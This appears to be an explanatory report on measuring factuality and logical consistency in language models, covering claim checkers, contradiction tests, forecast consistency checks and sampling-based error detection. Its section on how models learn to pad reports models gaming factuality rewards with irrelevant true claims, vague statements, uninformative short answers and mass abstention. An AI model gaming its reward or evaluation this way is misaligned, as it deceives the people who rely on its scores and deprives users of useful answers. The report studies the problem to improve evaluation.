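Two members of the team also labeled 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Among the claims on which they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so it probably understates precision. The task was hard for people too. The two annotators gave the same verdict on 78% of the claims, and both thought that 24 of the 300 items were not claims at all. The relevance filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the drops of 4 to 15 points are an upper limit.

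In the audit, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted, whereas in Zheng and colleagues' test VeriScore accepted 50% of the unsupported claims. These results seem hard to reconcile, but the two studies used different responses and different checking models. The audit's annotators also judged claims only against the retrieved evidence, so they could not catch a false claim that this evidence happened to support. An evaluator therefore can't rely on an error rate from another study and has to audit a sample of the responses being evaluated.

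### How models learn to pad

Developers also use factuality scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so the model learns to pad its answers if padding raises the score.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta saw this in an early experiment. Asked who Leon Wildes was, their model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B with several rewards and used GPT-4o to compare the new responses with the original model's.

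| Reward in training | Precision | Supported claims per response | Judge prefers the new response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

An evaluator who looked only at precision and the number of supported claims would choose the third model, even though the judge liked its answers least. Those answers included true general statements that had little to do with the question, which inflated both figures.

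Padding an answer with true claims can raise its reward even without a bonus for length. The precision term was S/(T + 1), where the extra 1 prevents division by zero. For the full answer with 16 of 20 claims supported, it is 0.76. Ten true but irrelevant claims raise it to 0.84. In Amatya and colleagues' reproduction, one response to a request for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez included a statement that the model had no information about him and an explanation of what garden designers do. It scored 0.93 for precision. That run left out a relevance bonus, which could have added at most 0.1 to a response about him.

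Amatya and colleagues give stronger evidence that models have an incentive to pad their answers than that they learn to do it. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained irrelevant true claims, but so did 36% to 46% of the biographies from every method that gave long answers. Their FactGRPO run was also only about a tenth as long as the original. Better evidence that models learn to pad comes from the Meta experiments and from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which used VeriScore as the reward for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The share of incorrect claims in the model's long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares answers for general quality, also fell, from 54.7 to 42.2. The model had learned to add irrelevant facts and to replace informative details with statements too general to be wrong.

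An all-or-nothing reward worked better. It is 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in the response and 0 otherwise, so adding a true claim can't raise it, but adding a claim that the documents contradict reduces it to 0. Training with this reward lowered the share of incorrect claims to 37.5% and left the AlpacaEval score almost unchanged at 53.9. This reward also had a loophole, because the model produced very short, uninformative answers when the training did too little to keep it close to its original behavior.

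If a score ignores abstentions, a model can also raise it by declining more questions. Amatya and colleagues used 500 SimpleQA questions to test a published model trained with KnowRL, and measured accuracy only on the questions it attempted, as its developers had done. Accuracy rose from 2.0% before the training to 5.7% after. But the share of questions the model declined rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

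Any model update may include training of this kind, so a higher factuality score does not rule out a decline in quality. Counting relevant supported, unsupported and irrelevant claims separately reveals padding. In the example with K at 20, the padded answer has the same 16 relevant supported claims and 4 unsupported ones as the full answer, plus 10 irrelevant ones.

### What this means for small declines

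A two-point drop in a model's F1@K after an update may be noise. Amatya and colleagues scored one model twice on 64 prompts, using SAFE with K at 100, and the results differed by 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +5. A change in the test version had a larger effect. The available version of LongFact, a set of prompts for long answers that FactAlign's developers had used, dated from 2026 instead of 2024, and this moved the scores of identical models by about 19 points. As with AA-Omniscience, only scores on the same version of the test are comparable.

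Missing evidence can also cause false alarms. If a search engine stops returning a useful page, true claims that depended on it become unsupported, and the model's score falls. The same happens if a new version of the model makes more claims that are true but hard to verify online.

As with short answers, much of this error disappears when the evaluator grades both versions in one session with the same prompts, extractor, checker, evidence source and K, because errors that affect both versions equally cancel out. When Amatya and colleagues scored FactAlign's published model and its baseline separately, the model was ahead by 2.72 points, which was within the range of variation between repeated runs. They then scored both in one session on 190 prompts and compared them prompt by prompt. The gain was almost the same, 2.68 points, but its confidence interval, 1.28 to 4.15, excluded zero. Paired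 tests like this can also detect declines.

Pairing does not remove the randomness in extraction, because the extractor still splits each version's responses separately. The evaluator can reduce this randomness by scoring the responses several times and averaging the scores, but this requires more searches and model calls.

Omissions are harder to fix because the evaluator would need a list of facts that a good answer should include, and Liu and colleagues point out that drawing up such a list also involves subjective choices. For a fixed set of prompts, though, the evaluator can draw up the list once and use it for every version.

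Checking errors also don't cancel out when they depend on how a version writes. A checker may do worse on long sentences or rare subjects, and one version may produce more of them. Amatya and colleagues checked every method with the same procedure, yet two methods scored below the original model when the evidence came from web search and above it when the evidence came from Wikipedia. Before acting on a small difference, an evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison with a second source of evidence to see whether the same version still scores higher.

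## Logical consistency within and between answers

An evaluator can find a contradiction without a reference answer or outside evidence. If a response says in one paragraph that a bridge opened in 1932 and in another that it opened in 1937, a reader who knows nothing about the bridge can tell that at least one date is wrong.

Evaluators look for three kinds of fault:

- Contradiction within a response: the response asserts claims that cannot all be true.
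- Contradiction between answers: the model's answers to separate but logically related questions cannot all be true. For example, it says in one conversation that Ana is older than Ben, in another that Ben is older than Carla, and in a third that Carla is older than Ana.
- A conclusion that does not follow: the reasons given could all be true and the conclusion false. For example, "All cats are mammals and Rex is a mammal, so Rex is a cat."

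A response contradicts itself if its reasons and conclusion cannot all be true together. Its conclusion follows if the reasons cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. The reasons in the response about Rex allow him to be a cat, as it concludes, but also a dog, so the response is consistent but its reasoning is invalid. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a response that is both inconsistent and invalid. It derives x = 3, confirms this by substitution, and then gives x = 5 as the final answer.

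Checking whether a conclusion necessarily follows from its premises works well for mathematics and logic puzzles. In other subjects, good reasons often make a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it, so a judge has to decide whether the support is strong enough. Bad reasoning can also lead to a true answer, which would still get full marks for accuracy.

### When two statements really conflict

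Wang and colleagues built PatternEval, a set of 2,415 questions about images, to find faults that accuracy scores miss. Their instructions to the LLM judge define a contradiction strictly. Two statements contradict each other only if all of these conditions hold:

- They concern the same object, quantity or conclusion.
- They apply under the same conditions, at the same time and with the same conventions of measurement.
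- They cannot both be true.
- The response still asserts both, so it has not withdrawn either one or offered it only as an alternative.

The table applies the conditions to some hard cases.

| Response | Contradiction? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1932. Correction: it opened in 1937." | No | The response withdraws the first date |
| "The vase is probably from 1450, but 1500 is also possible." | No | It offers alternatives and asserts neither |
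| "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 90 °C at 3,000 meters." | No | The conditions differ |
| "The flat is close to the station. It is a long walk from the station." | Unclear | "Close" could mean close by car |
| "The bridge opened in 1932," when it opened in 1937 | No | The date is wrong but conflicts with nothing else in the response |
| "The picture has six circles, three on the left and four on the right." | Yes | Three and four make seven |

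When a term is vague, the judge has to look for a reasonable reading on which both statements are true. If there is one, the response is unclear but not contradictory.

Contradictions this strict are rare in strong models. Wang and colleagues tested 25 model configurations with and without extended reasoning and found contradictions in 2.7% of responses on average. With reasoning on, the rate ranged from 0.05% for ByteDance's Seed-2.1-Pro to 34% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a tiny open model. Rates in ordinary use would differ because the team chose questions that provoke contradictions.

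Only about 54% of the contradictions the judge reported in 2,500 human-labeled responses were real, although this sample deliberately included many disputed cases. Such false reports can hide a decline in quality. Suppose a judge detects 70% of contradictory responses and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If the true rate of contradiction doubles from 1% to 2%, the reported rate rises only from 2.7% to 3.4%.

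### Checking claims in pairs

A method that takes less compute uses a natural language inference classifier, a model trained to decide whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The evaluator extracts the claims from a response and runs the classifier on every pair. In *LegalWiz* (2025), which tested detectors on contradictions in legal documents, such a classifier found 81.6% of the self-contradictions, but only 37.3% of the contradictions it reported were real.

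A response with n claims has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of claims, so 20 claims make 190 pairs and 40 make 780. Suppose a classifier wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of compatible pairs and these errors are independent. A consistent response with 5 claims then has about a 10% chance of at least one false report, and one with 20 claims has about an 85% chance. A new version of a model that merely writes longer answers would therefore seem to contradict itself more often. Dividing the number of reports by the number of pairs removes this effect, but it also gives a single real contradiction in a long response very little weight.

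Checking claims in pairs also misses some contradictions. Any two of the claims about Ana, Ben and Carla are compatible, but all three cannot be true together. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that a conflict can depend on every claim in a set, however large. Checking every possible group is impractical, since 20 claims form more than a million groups.

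Their system instead uses an LLM judge to check whether the whole set is consistent. If it is not, the system splits the set and searches for the smallest group that still conflicts. The two halves may each be consistent but conflict when combined, so the system includes one half in each check while narrowing down the other. With a perfect judge, the number of calls needed to find a conflict among k of n claims grows roughly with k log n. Real judges become less reliable as the set gets larger.

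### Families of related questions

Users seldom ask several versions of the same question, so contradictions between answers rarely appear in live traffic. Evaluators therefore write sets of questions whose correct answers depend on one another.

| Relation | Example | Rule for the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Is the ground wet?" and "Is the ground not wet?" | They must be opposite |
| Double negation | "Is the ground wet?" and "Is it not the case that the ground is not wet?" | They must match |
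| Contraposition | The same question after "If it is raining, the ground is wet" and after "If the ground is not wet, it is not raining" | They must match |
| Transitivity | "Is Ana older than Ben?", "Is Ben older than Carla?" and "Is Ana older than Carla?" | If the first two are yes, so is the third |

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) describes CRTBench, a set of 1,750 questions in 350 families. Each family has a base question and four reformulations, such as a negation, a double negation, a contrapositive or a rewording in the passive voice. The model must answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but its family consistency was only 60.3%.

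Family consistency requires all five answers to be right, so it measures accuracy as well as consistency. A model that answered every question in the family as if cats were not mammals would be consistent, but it would fail the family.

Requiring all five answers to be right inevitably lowers the score somewhat. If each answer had a 98.9% chance of being right and the errors were independent, the model would pass about 95% of the families. It passed only 60.3% because some reformulations are much harder than the base questions. GPT-5.4-mini answered both the base question and the reformulation correctly in 98.7% of cases for the passive voice, 84.6% for double negation and 72.4% for contraposition.

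The two published scores also set limits on how often a model contradicted itself. If the base answer is right and another answer in the family is wrong, the two conflict, and the share of such families is the base accuracy minus the family score. Families with a wrong base answer may or may not contain a conflict, because all five answers could be wrong but consistent with each other. The last two columns of the table are calculated this way.

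| Model | Base accuracy | Family score | Conflicts, at least | Conflicts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 38.6% | 39.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% | 10.6% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 12.3% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% | 6.3% | 13.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 1.7% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini's low score therefore reflects contradictions in well over a third of the families. For GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, about half of the failures could be consistent errors rather than contradictions.

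GPT-5.4 had the same family score at both reasoning settings, so comparing only those scores would miss two large changes in its answers. More reasoning raised its score on nested negations from 50% to 94% but lowered its score on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%. On the 250 "all" and "some" questions, it answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times with the extra reasoning, always wrongly, and only five times without it.

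Gu and Chen generated their questions from templates and used one main prompt, so the results may not carry over to questions in users' own words. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". Most models leaned toward "yes" or toward "no" regardless of the question. Changing how a question expressed its negation, for example from "incorrect" to "not correct", shifted accuracy by up to 64 percentage points. A model that always answers "yes" contradicts itself on every negated pair but passes every paraphrase test, so an evaluator needs both kinds of test and several wordings.

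Negation also causes errors in open questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that models had answered correctly and added a "not", as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of the answers stayed the same. The rate was about 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it originally. If the "not" is taken literally, "Madrid" cannot be the right answer to both versions, but such questions are unusual, and a model may treat the "not" as a typo.

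Random answers also satisfy some rules more often than others. A model that answered by flipping a coin would satisfy the negation rule half the time. It would satisfy a rule of the form "if the first answer is yes, the second must be yes" three quarters of the time, because only one of the four combinations of answers breaks it. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with (W − W₀)/(1 − W₀), where W is the model's score and W₀ is the score expected by chance. A raw score of 0.8 becomes 0.6 for the negation rule and 0.2 for the implication rule.

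For questions about a shared set of facts, the judge can be replaced by a logic solver, a program that determines whether a set of formal statements can all be true. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) gave models case files, such as scheduling rules, with about five related questions each. For each question, the model had to say whether a statement followed from the file, contradicted it or could not be determined from it. A language model translated the answers into formal logic, and the solver checked them together with the file. When five open models answered each question separately, they got 74% to 80% of the questions right, but only 46% to 56% of their sets of answers were consistent. People checked the translation in 100 cases and found it wrong in 8.

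### Probabilities that cannot all be right

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to an event and 0.5 to the event not happening. Each probability can serve as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if that outcome occurs. A bettor who accepts these prices as fair will buy both tickets for 1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor receives 1 and loses 0.20 whatever happens. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the bettor would be certain to lose money by selling both tickets.

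Bruno de Finetti proved the general result that a set of probabilities rules out a guaranteed loss if and only if it obeys the laws of probability. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes the largest guaranteed loss per unit staked as a label-free metric for language models. In the example it is 0.10, because the two tickets have a total stake of 2. An evaluator can compute it before the outcomes are known, which is particularly useful for forecasts about distant events.

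In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied four checks to forecasts by two OpenAI models. The table gives the share of strong violations, meaning those that scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
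| Paraphrase | Rewording a question does not change the probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | A predicted world record, for example, never gets worse in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Randomness explained little of this inconsistency. The team found less than a fifth as many strong violations when they repeated exactly the same question four times as when they paraphrased it. When they instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, strong violations of the negation check fell to 2.9%, but those of the paraphrase check rose to 17.3%, and those of Bayes' rule did not fall. A good result on one check is therefore poor evidence of how a model will do on the others.

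Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten checks. Their metric gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. For a probability p of an event and q of its negation, the violation is −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)). This gives about 0.01 for 0.5 and 0.6, the team's threshold for failing a check, and about 0.06 for 0.89 and 0.01, although both sums miss 1 by 0.1. The pair of 0.7 and 0.5 scores about 0.04, although its sum misses 1 by 0.2. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs.

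The team also examined whether consistent models made better forecasts by comparing each forecaster's violations with its Brier score, a measure of forecasting error. The correlation for all ten checks together was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the question set and the method of scoring violations. The best single check required P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B), and its correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.92. Correlations for the negation check ranged from −0.36 to 0.67.

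Consistency thus carries some information about accuracy, but the study covered few forecasters, and more capable models tend to be better at both. The correlations also compare different models, so they do not establish that a single model becomes less consistent when its accuracy falls, which is what an operator looking for degradation needs to know.

Making forecasts more consistent does not reliably make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions and found no reliable improvement in accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of adjusting forecasts by GPT-5.1. Moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent set reduced the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model to reconcile the forecasts also removed every violation, but it raised the Brier score by 4.0%.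 The best method, which trained a model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts before adjusting them, reduced the score by 9.3% but left some inconsistencies. Without the reasoning, the reduction was 2.7%.

The measured inconsistency also depends on how the evaluator obtains the probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested the open model Qwen3.8-27B on negated pairs. The average violation was 0.122 for probabilities the model stated in words and 0.293 for those computed from its first output token. A comparison between two versions is valid only if the evaluator obtains the probabilities the same way for both.

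### From contradiction to error

If a model asserts several statements that cannot all be true, at least one is false, and an evaluator can know this without knowing the correct answer. As Fluri and colleagues point out, the contradiction does not show which statement is wrong.

Consistency does not show that answers are correct, because false statements can also be consistent with each other. In a test on financial questions, *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) found that 60% of the wrong answers had a consistency of at least 0.80 across altered versions of the question. For 78% of these, or almost half of all the wrong answers, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

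When a yes-or-no question is asked together with its negation, exactly one answer is right if the two contradict each other, and both are right or both are wrong if they are consistent. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed 1 − v/2, where v is the share of pairs that are contradictory. The table compares a baseline with three possible successors on 100 pairs.

| Version | Both right | Both wrong | Contradictory | Accuracy |
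|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 10 | 10 | 85% |
| Makes more scattered errors | 70 | 10 | 20 | 80% |
| Makes more consistent errors | 60 | 35 | 5 | 62.5% |
| Corrects half of each consistent error | 80 | 0 | 20 | 90% |

The version with the largest decline in accuracy has the fewest contradictions, so an operator who measured only consistency would mistake it for an improvement. The last version contradicts itself twice as often as the baseline but is more accurate. It gets one answer right in each of the ten pairs where the baseline got both wrong. A rise in contradictions is therefore a reason to test accuracy, but it does not prove that accuracy has fallen.

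The objection that context can justify different answers is sound for probabilities, because two different forecasts can each be reasonable given different information. A forecast should change when news arrives, and a model may find a different web page on its second search. Andrews also doubts that a model's probabilities should agree across different roles, such as a weather forecaster and another assigned persona, and recommends testing within one role. For fixed facts, context can only change what is responsible for the error. If two supplied documents give different dates for the same event, a model that repeats each date has followed its sources, but at least one of its answers is still false.

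The test questions may also be at fault. A supposed paraphrase can describe a slightly different event, in which case two conflicting answers may both be right. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that they may have missed some faulty ones. As models improve and real contradictions become rarer, faulty questions will cause a larger share of the reported contradictions, just as faulty reference answers cause a larger share of the reported errors in accuracy tests.

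A more serious problem with using consistency to measure quality is that a model can score well by evading questions. A forecaster that gives every event a probability of 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks. It fails the check on conditional probabilities, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, which is a good reason to include harder checks. In the case files of Salla and colleagues, the answer "unknown" commits the model to nothing, so a model that always gave it would have a perfect consistency score. They therefore reported the share of "unknown" answers. That share stayed between 16% and 19% while their method for repairing contradictions raised consistency, so evasion did not explain the gain. An evaluator comparing two versions can also report this share, and can use a sample of questions with known answers to check whether the "unknown" answers are justified.

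## Agreement among repeated answers

Evaluators can also look for errors without reference answers by asking a model the same question several times and comparing its answers. A language model picks each word at random from the likely next words, so its answers can differ. In *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), Manakul, Liusie and Gales explain why this variation can reveal errors. A model gives "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a", but many professions are about equally likely after "John Smith is a", so the model may name a different one each time. Details that change between answers are therefore more likely to be invented.

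Agreement is the extent to which repeated answers have the same meaning, which is different from logical consistency. If a model is asked to name a desert animal and answers "camel" once and "scorpion" the next time, its answers disagree even though both are true. If it gives the same self-contradictory answer ten times, its answers agree perfectly.

### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of a response in four steps:

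1. The model writes the response at temperature zero.
2. It answers the same prompt 20 more times at temperature 1, which leaves its normal randomness in place.
3. A checker compares each sentence of the response with each of the 20 samples. In one version, a natural language inference classifier estimates how likely the sample is to contradict the sentence. In another, an LLM judge decides whether the sample supports the sentence, which scores 0 for yes and 1 for no.
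4. The sentence's score is the average over the samples. If 15 of the 20 do not support it, the score is 0.75.

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, and annotators found inaccuracies in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. They scored each detection method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are inaccurate, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4 with the judge and 92.5 with the classifier, compared with 87.5 for the best measure based on GPT-3's own word probabilities and 73.0 for random flagging. High scores were easy to reach because inaccurate sentences were so common. On the harder task of finding wholly fabricated sentences in partly accurate passages, the judge version scored 53.2 and random flagging scored 29.7.

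### Semantic entropy

"Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. The model answers a question ten times at temperature 1. A language model then puts two answers in the same group if, given the question, each implies the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

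H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

This is the discrete version, which needs only the text of the answers. The standard version weights each group by the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in it and performs about equally well.

Suppose a model is asked ten times which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Seven answers name the correct protein, KRAS G12C, two name KRAS G12D and one names KRAS G12V. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

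| Meanings among ten answers | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 |
| All different | 2.30 |

Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 whether they are all right or all wrong. A split of 5 and 5 has a lower entropy than a split of 7, 2 and 1, even though its most frequent answer appears 5 times rather than 7. Entropy can therefore rank questions differently from another common measure of agreement, the share of samples that give the most frequent answer.

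Evaluators usually measure how well such a score detects errors by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, and entropy computed without grouping by meaning averaged 0.691. The grouping sometimes fails. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged a likely error.

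Later studies report very different AUROCs for semantic entropy, even with the same model and test. For Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on the trivia set TriviaQA, *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) reports 0.69, *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports 0.82 and *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports 0.88. The model answered only 6% of the questions correctly in the first study and 64% in the third, so their procedures must have differed greatly. The 0.69 rests on 12 correct answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.86. A simple measure of word overlap scored 0.84 in that study, a statistical tie with semantic entropy. As with claim checkers, the evaluator has to measure detection on the model and questions being evaluated.

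Some figures are higher because they measure something other than agreement. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports 0.999 for "self-consistency" over ten samples, but this score counts the correct samples, which requires reference answers.

### Claims in long answers

Two accurate biographies of the same person can differ because they cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues deal with this by splitting a biography into claims and, for each claim, having a language model write questions that the claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three times, and the entropy of these answers together with the original claim gives the score.

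A simpler method compares each claim directly with other complete responses to the same prompt. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches and several others on biographies and on questions about science and geography. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, wrote the responses. For the best variant of each method, the table gives the range of AUROCs across the ten combinations of model and question set. The numbers of calls come from the study's formulas, applied to a response with 25 claims.

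| Method | AUROC | Extra language model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each claim with ten other responses | 0.67–0.79 | 11 |
| Link claims and responses in a graph and score the best-connected claims highest | 0.66–0.80 | about 31 |
| Write a question for each claim and answer it repeatedly | 0.56–0.65 | about 176 |
| Compare each sentence with ten other responses | 0.57–0.72 | 10 |

The question-based method takes the most computation and is the least effective at detection, partly because many claims are hard to turn into good questions. From the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor, a model might write "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so correct answers can vary. Farquhar and colleagues had better results with larger claims.

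Claim scores also show where in a response the likely errors are. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of accurate claims rose from 72% to about 90%. *FactSelfCheck* (2025), which extends SelfCheckGPT to individual facts, found that scores for individual facts were a better basis for correcting errors than scores for whole sentences.

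### Errors that repeat

All these methods assume that a model's errors vary. Farquhar and colleagues limit their claims to confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A misconception learned from the training data can produce the same wrong answer every time.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well semantic entropy detects self-consistent errors, where 15 samples all have the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. The definition nearly guarantees the low scores, because no right answer can have lower entropy than an error whose meaning never varies.

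In the same study, larger models made fewer errors that varied between answers, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors may therefore make up a growing share of all errors as models improve. More recent models still make repeated errors. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) asked models to follow tangled paths in images and report a sequence of eight colors. When two runs of GPT-5.4 both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 46.5% of the time, although a great many wrong sequences were possible.

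Training can make answers more alike without making them more accurate. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared the base version of Qwen3-14B with the version trained to follow instructions and match human preferences. All ten sampled answers had the same meaning on 1.0% of questions for the base version and 28.5% for the trained one. The effect depends on the training recipe, and the rate was between 0.5% and 5.5% for several other trained models. Agreement can also remain a useful signal after further training. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, three fine-tuning methods raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.82 to between 0.87 and 0.88.

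A low sampling temperature has a similar effect, because the model nearly always picks the most likely words, whether or not they are right. On TruthfulQA, Liu grouped answers by shared word pairs and found that they had a single meaning in 62% of cases at a temperature of 0.3, 40% at 1.0 and 38% at 1.5. Grouping by similarity of meaning gave a rate of 79% at a temperature of 1.0, so the grouping method mattered more than the temperature. However, moderate changes in temperature may hardly affect detection. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, semantic entropy's AUROC for the original model stayed between 0.82 and 0.83 at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.0.

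### Right answers that vary

Agreement also misleads when a question has several right answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested this with 539 matched sets of questions. In each set, one version had a single right answer, and another asked for any one of several, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The study scored each method on how well it picked out wrong answers to reject, with 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the questions with one right answer and 0.429 on those with several. All 16 methods scored lower on the questions with several right answers.

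Ambiguous questions cause the opposite problem. A third version of each question left out a detail needed to answer it, so the right response was to ask for clarification. Models often chose one reading instead, which made their uncertainty look lower than it should have been. In live traffic, agreement could therefore rise or fall because users' questions changed, even if the model stayed the same.

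### The cost of extra samples

Drawing ten extra answers to every question makes generation about eleven times as expensive, not counting the cost of comparing them. SelfCheckGPT's judge version needs about 160 judge calls for an eight-sentence passage. Evaluators can save money by drawing fewer samples. With four samples instead of 20, the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's scores and human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Bouchard and colleagues found negligible gains beyond five samples when they compared sentences with other responses. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) varies the number of samples by question, drawing more where the entropy estimate is still uncertain. An operator can also check only a fraction of live traffic, since ten extra answers to 1% of questions add only about 10% to the cost of generation.

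*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling altogether. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the semantic entropy from the model's internal activations during a single pass. It requires access to those activations, which customers of a hosted model usually lack. An even simpler substitute is the probability the model gave to its own answer. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* gives these AUROCs for Llama 3.2 3B:

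| Question set | Semantic entropy | Probe | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.884 | 0.723 | 0.664 |
| BioASQ (life sciences) | 0.737 | 0.697 | 0.656 |
| MedicalQA (medicine) | 0.688 | 0.626 | 0.690 |

The substitutes lose a great deal on trivia, but on the medical questions the answer's own probability did as well as semantic entropy.

Word probabilities can also help detect errors that repeat across samples. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) looked at questions where every sample had the same meaning. On six of seven question sets, the typical wrong answer still had less certain word choices than the typical right one. A second model may help more. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But models share some misconceptions. Ding (2026), in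 *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong options as GPT models more often than chance would explain.

### Agreement in two versions

Agreement can rise because a model becomes more accurate or because its answers vary less, and sometimes both happen. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so the parameters were identical in each comparison. Reasoning made the models more accurate, but it also made their remaining errors more alike. On a set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Errors were more alike with reasoning in all ten comparisons, and in all nine that could be repeated using only problems on which both modes made errors.

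On 48 graduate-level science questions, Ding found that an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's samples gave its most common answer, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The most common answer was right 48% of the time for both models, so switching to the larger one because of its higher agreement would not have improved accuracy on these questions. In Ding's larger dataset, GPT-4.1's answers to graduate-level science questions were wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of the samples agreed.

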